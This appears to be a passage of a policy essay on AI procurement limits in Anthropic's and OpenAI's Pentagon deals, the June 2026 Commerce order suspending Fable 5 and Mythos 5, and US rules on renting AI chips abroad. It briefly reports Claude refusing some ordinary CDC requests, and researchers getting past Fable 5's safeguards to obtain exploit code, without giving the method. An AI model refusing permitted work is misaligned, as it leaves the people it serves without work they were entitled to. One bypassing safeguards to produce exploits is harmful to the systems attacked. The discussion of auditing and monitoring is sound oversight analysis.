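A supplier's employees with security clearances can see how the government customer uses the model and can object from inside. But they may not be free to tell their own managers what they saw. Microsoft also had to consider this problem after reviewing the Israeli military's use of its services.

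Anthropic had firmer written bans but almost no way to check whether the military followed them. OpenAI accepted weaker written limits in return for protections that might let it see or block more. Which arrangement constrains the military more depends on details that neither company has published in full, such as whether the Pentagon can order a filter switched off.

GSA has proposed a contract clause on lawful government use, which would extend the Pentagon's principle to other agencies. The clause binds nobody until it is in a contract. If it only overrides the supplier's usage policy, it would stop the supplier from suing or suspending an agency over a lawful use. If it also covers the model's own refusals, the supplier would have to change the product.

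An incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025 shows why an agency might want the second kind. The ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the CDC's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the CDC was unhappy with the result. A general ban on refusals would also have fixed it, but could have removed safeguards that the agency wanted to keep.

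### Who should decide?

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut off money, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. If each supplier adds its own rules, soldiers may also have to remember which model allows which task, and a rule that made sense in an office may fail in an emergency. No military would want to depend on a phone call to a supplier during a missile attack, yet Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the bans.

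Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond the usage limits. Amodei says he accepts that the military makes operational decisions, and that the two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas", according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon did have one real reason for concern, because an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to another supplier. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says that media reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop the use.

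Anthropic's side of the argument is that nobody has to sell a product for a use they believe is unsafe, and that the company that trained a model usually knows more than its customer about how the model fails. "Lawful" is also a weaker standard than it sounds when the law is out of date, the customer's own lawyers interpret it, and secrecy keeps courts from reviewing most uses.

The government can decide what the military does while the supplier decides what it sells, if each side is free to walk away. This works only if the government has other suppliers and a supplier that refuses loses no more than the sale. The Pentagon had other suppliers, as its quick move to OpenAI and Google shows. But Anthropic lost more than the sale, because the designation also made other companies stop using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

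The compromise would look worse if every leading lab insisted on the same ban, since a few companies could then block something Congress had approved. The opposite problem is more immediate. Hegseth's January order applies to all AI contracts, so a lab that wants any limit beyond the law has to give up the Pentagon as a customer. Israel reportedly got similar freedom from Google and Amazon in the Nimbus contract, but it set the terms before the companies bid.

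### What is a limit worth if the supplier can't see a breach?

How well a contract deters a breach depends on the chance of discovery and the size of the penalty. Suppose a forbidden use is worth $10 million to a customer, and the supplier has a 5% chance of learning about it. If the customer cares only about money, the penalty has to exceed $200 million (10/0.05) to deter it, which is as much as Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon's AI office could have been worth in total. If the chance of discovery were 50%, a penalty of just over $20 million would be enough.

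Anthropic's remedies were also weak. It couldn't switch off the installed model, so it could only sue, ask its partners to act or refuse to supply the next version. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, threatening to withhold something the military relies on might itself look like a supply chain risk.

The two bans probably still had some value. Most officials follow the rules they have signed, even if nobody is watching, and a worried employee or a government lawyer can cite a written ban. A written ban also matters after a leak, as it did when press reports led Microsoft to act against an Israeli military unit.

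The Pentagon spent months fighting two bans that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, which suggests it expected its staff to obey them. This evidence is only suggestive, however, because Hegseth may have cared more about the precedent than about either banned use.

A cleared auditor, rather than the supplier, could do the checking. Claude Gov already records risk scores for prompts, so the auditor could review the highest-scoring ones and tell Anthropic only whether the Pentagon had broken a limit. This might catch an attempt to run a weapon, but it could miss mass surveillance made up of millions of requests that each score as harmless. A numerical limit would be easier to audit. For example, the contract could forbid using Claude on the records of more than 10,000 Americans without a court order, and the auditor could then count records without judging anyone's purpose.

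The auditor would need some independence from the officials it checked, and the power to report to Congress if they ignored it. Requiring the supplier to report problems would add little. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, but a company in Anthropic's position can't report misuse it has no way of seeing.

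## Export controls on rented compute and model access

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon was a customer that wanted different terms. When a government acts as a regulator instead, a contract offers little protection, because courts won't make a company break the law to keep a promise. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. That night Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

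### A private letter with worldwide effect

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reproduces the wording of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter, which covered exports "to any destination worldwide", transfers to any foreign person, and "deemed exports". Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, so Anthropic needed a licence even for its own foreign engineers in San Francisco.

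Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The legal basis was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Commerce relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a regulation about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. But in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised that using software remotely, without receiving its code, was not an export. Someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 receives an answer without receiving the model. In addition, the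 military intelligence regulation applies only to particular countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered citizens of every country except the United States.

BIS can issue an is-informed letter quickly. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that such letters don't need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). That speed is valuable in an emergency, but fewer officials check the evidence before a company has to shut down a product.

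### Why everyone lost access

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. and took effect immediately. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A business customer may connect thousands of employees through one account, and the lab sees only the account. Few business customers would have remained if Anthropic had excluded those with foreign staff. If 5% of a company's employees are foreign nationals, a randomly chosen team of 50 has about an 8% chance of including none (0.95^50).

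The cut-off also affected services that resell Claude. Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft Foundry and the programming tool GitHub Copilot all lost Fable 5 at once, and sessions already running began to fail, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026). A company could therefore lose a feature even if it had never signed a contract with Anthropic.

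Some customers also had to find out where they were using the model. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised companies to search their software for indirect connections to the model, including tools that automatically adopt the newest model. It also warned them not to move work to an older model before checking that their contracts with their own customers allowed it.

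### How strong was the case for the order?

A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, triggered the decision. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Amazon was Anthropic's investor, chip supplier and reseller, and its researchers' finding led to Fable 5 being taken off the market. Kessler would not confirm a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risks.

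Anthropic complied with the directive but objected the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that no leading lab could release a new model if every such finding led to a recall. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said this should happen through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

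Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks and reported that several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. It also reported that every model it tried, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, withholding Fable 5 did very little to keep this particular technique from Chinese military intelligence. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but outsiders can repeat a test like this more easily than they can check an unpublished government assessment.

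The government's better argument is that the bypass, though small, might have led to a broader way around the safeguards, and nobody could rule that out on the first evening. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself says can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. This supports a short pause while experts investigate. It is a weaker reason for a ban that also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem.

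### Partial return and withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained unavailable.

Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if the main worry is who has access, because it had only a small group of known users, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The order also suggests that the government could have exempted Mythos 5's users on the first day.

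Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, saying BIS had evaluated the risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as quickly as possible, so customers who used it through those clouds had no fixed date for its return.

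Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about misuse and compute for testing.

An executive order of 2 June had already set up a voluntary system in which labs can show the government a model up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next lab take part, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal". A lab that can lose its best product overnight will probably feel some pressure to take part.

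### Buying a chip and renting one

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and in 2023 it extended the restrictions to Chinese companies' offices and subsidiaries in other countries. The rules were less clear about renting computing capacity. A company in Shanghai can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result without any chip entering China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long advised that supplying computing capacity was a service outside its rules.

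Southeast Asian countries soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote use (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The Senate has not passed it. Around the start of December, some lawmakers hoped to attach this and other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Reuters, in The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

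BIS's interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It concerns companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran (called "restricted companies" below). Anyone who supplies advanced chips to an overseas data centre needs a licence if they know that the data centre will give restricted companies more than a set amount of computing power.

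BIS measures that power as total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit is a total TPP of 12 million, which is roughly that of 750 H100s. The table shows how the limit applies to a data centre with 10,000 H100s.

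| H100s rented to restricted companies | Share of the site | Total TPP | Position under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 7.9 million | Below the limit |
| 1,000 | 10% | 15.8 million | Licence needed |
| 6,000 | 60% | 95 million | Licence needed, and BIS says a 2023 rule already required one |

The limit is low. Even running nonstop at full 8-bit speed, 750 H100s would need about two years to reach the 10^26 operations that once triggered US reporting of a training run. At a more realistic third of that speed, they would need more than six. Splitting the work between sites that share workloads doesn't avoid the limit, because BIS counts them together. A data centre can exceed the limit without a licence if restricted companies use it only to recommend products or content, but not if the same system generates new content.

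#### Can BIS do this without a new law?

The rule formally controls chips, not computing services. If a data centre in Malaysia stops renting its chips to a Malaysian bank and starts renting them to a Chinese lab, BIS treats the change as a "transfer (in-country)", even though the chips haven't moved. The data centre's owner then needs permission, whether or not it imported the chips.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) raises doubts about whether existing law authorizes all of the new rule. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed more authority. But export rules have long depended on how a buyer will use a product, and the new rule can be read as adding one more prohibited use. That argument is strongest for new chips shipped to a site that already has a large Chinese customer, and weaker for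 chips that arrived years ago.

The rule is about overseas data centres, so it also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas. Only the pending act would clearly let BIS regulate such rentals.

### Who has to check the customer?

In January 2024 Commerce proposed making US cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, but the proposal isn't binding until the department issues a final rule. The November rule's duties already apply, but they fall on the chip supply chain. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS expects an exporter to obtain records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including who owns them directly or indirectly. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve the problem before shipping.

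These duties will change private contracts. A chip seller needs a right to see the data centre's customer records, and the data centre needs its customers to disclose their owners and report any change in ownership. A neocloud that resells capacity has to include the same terms in its contracts with its own customers. Otherwise a restricted company could rent through a middleman, and the data centre might not find out before BIS does.

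The Cloud Security Act, a US bill from June 2026, would take a lighter approach by letting cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (IANS, *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole*, 2026). A company that finds a suspicious customer would still have to weigh reporting it against losing the customer's rent.

Nvidia has added conditions of its own. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access* cites a CNBC report that Nvidia won't sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese customers. It will also require some foreign cloud companies to use its technology for tracking where chips are. The share of chips rented is a poor measure of risk, though, because a company with 100,000 chips could satisfy Nvidia's policy while renting 49,000 to a Chinese lab, about 65 times the government's limit.

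### Chips sent abroad with conditions

The best-known US-backed project of this kind is Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi announced in May 2025. G42, an Emirati technology company, is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The site's owner is therefore outside the United States, but US officials have direct legal power over its operators. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy Nvidia chips equivalent to up to 35,000 GB300s, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements.

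That announcement did not name an auditor or specify what would follow a breach. The 2026 rule supplies some of the missing detail. Restricted companies can't use more than 12 million TPP at the site without a BIS licence, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that advanced chips sent to the UAE need a licence unless only preapproved entities take part. The most practical penalty is probably the loss of that approval. A data centre that can't import new chips will be out of date within a few years, even if nobody can force its operator to return the old ones.

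More detail is public about the chips that the United States is willing to let China buy. In January 2026 BIS published conditions for certain less powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, in the Federal Register. For each product, a seller can ship at most half as many chips to China and Macau as it ships to US customers. The buyer owns and runs the chips, and must screen out remote users on US prohibited lists.

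The seller must give BIS a list of intended remote users with ties to China, Russia and several other countries, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. An independent US laboratory must also test each shipment before export to confirm how powerful the chips are. The test cannot show who later logs in to the chips, so for that BIS depends largely on the Chinese buyer's checks of its own customers. This has mattered little so far, since Nvidia reported in August that it had almost no revenue from selling chips to Chinese data centres.

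### A Chinese tenant in Jakarta

In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal traced about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to a data centre in Jakarta. Aivres, a US server maker partly owned by the Chinese company Inspur, had sold them to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. The computing customer was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, which said it followed US export rules and did no military research.

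Both statements may be true. Each company in the chain could point to BIS's advice that renting out computing was not an export. Under the November rule, a cluster of this size would need a licence, because its Blackwell chips have a TPP of roughly 36,000 each and together exceed the limit about sevenfold. BIS now says that exporters have needed a licence since 2023 if a Chinese company was to use most of a data centre's computing power. On that view, the Jakarta sale may have been illegal when it was made, although Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's account of past deals contestable.

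The evidence in other cases is weaker. The Trump administration alleged that Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, used Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. NDTV Profit also cites JPMorgan's finding that the share of Nvidia's revenue billed to Singapore addresses rose from 8% to 22% after the controls began. A billing address doesn't show where the chips went, so the rise is suggestive at most.

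### Who pays when a government stops the service?

A contract can deal with a government order in several ways:

| Clause | What it does | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with law | Lets a party stop doing what the order forbids | The customer, unless its payments also fall |
| Change of law | Divides the cost of new legal duties, and may allow a new price or an exit | Whichever party the clause names |
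| Force majeure | Excuses a party that an outside event prevents from performing | The customer loses the service, and the clause may or may not reduce its minimum payment |

In June, customers bore the loss because Anthropic had the right to suspend its service without liability. A software company might earn $300,000 a month from a product built on Fable 5 and pay $100,000 a month for the model's responses. If the product is down for 18 days of a 30-day month, the company loses $180,000 in revenue. If it pays only for what it uses, it saves $60,000 in fees, so its net loss is $120,000. If it owes the $100,000 as a minimum, it saves nothing and loses the full $180,000. A change-of-law clause that reduced the minimum in proportion to the downtime would shift $60,000 of that loss to Anthropic.

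Many customers could limit their losses by switching to Opus 4.8, which the order didn't cover. Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a "contractual right and license" to use it (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). It sued the government rather than Anthropic (The Next Web, 2026), which was sensible because Anthropic's terms would have let it recover little. But the government withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court with little to overturn.

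Many change-of-law clauses cover new statutes, regulations and published rulings. Lutnick's June order was a private letter to one company, so it might not count as a change of "law" under a narrowly worded clause. A better clause would cover any binding order from a public authority and specify what happens to customers who fall outside the order but whom the supplier can't separate from those it covers.

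The sums are larger for compute. Suppose a Malaysian data centre has rented 5,000 H100s to a Chinese lab at $2.50 per chip per hour, or about $110 million a year, with four years left on the contract. It has until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". Without a licence, it could cut the lab back to 750 chips and keep about $16 million a year in rent. While chips are scarce, it could probably find new tenants for the other 4,250. In a glut, it might lose most of the remaining $94 million a year and still owe its lenders.

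A change-of-law clause could make the lab compensate the owner, or let both sides end the contract. But if BIS is right that the 2023 rule already banned such rentals, the law hasn't changed, and the clause may not apply. The lab could also argue that the owner had promised a service it was never allowed to sell. Force majeure may not help either side, because courts are often reluctant to excuse a party for a risk it could have foreseen, and anyone who signed after the House vote in January 2026 had fair warning.

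### Security gains and lost access

The June order produced some security benefits. Anthropic closed the reported bypass, and the government gained earlier access to future models. The shutdown itself probably contributed little to this, because Anthropic already had a team working on such bypasses and said it wanted to cooperate. Threatening a shutdown, with a deadline of a few days, might have achieved the same.

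The order harmed some of the people it was meant to protect. Approved organisations had been using Mythos 5 to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems, and they lost access to it for two weeks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. Customers abroad learned that the US government could remove a model from their products in one evening. Some of them may now prefer open-weight models, which no government can switch off once people have downloaded them, and many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

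The case for controlling rented compute is stronger than the case for controlling model access. A Chinese lab can't copy chip time the way it might copy a leaked model, so denying it rentals leaves it with less compute. Large clusters are also easier to count than prompts. And if the government restricts chip sales but not rentals, a company can avoid the restriction by renting the chips.

Allowing some rentals still has a security benefit, because a provider can end a rental in minutes but nobody can recall a chip after selling it. The provider also learns something about its customer from billing records and power readings. A Chinese lab that can't rent will turn to smuggled or Chinese-made chips, whose use the United States can neither monitor nor stop. BIS could keep some of this oversight and control by licensing data centres that keep good records and agree to cut off a customer on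 request. Refusing all licences would slow the lab down but give up that oversight and control, so it is worth doing only if replacement chips are hard to find.
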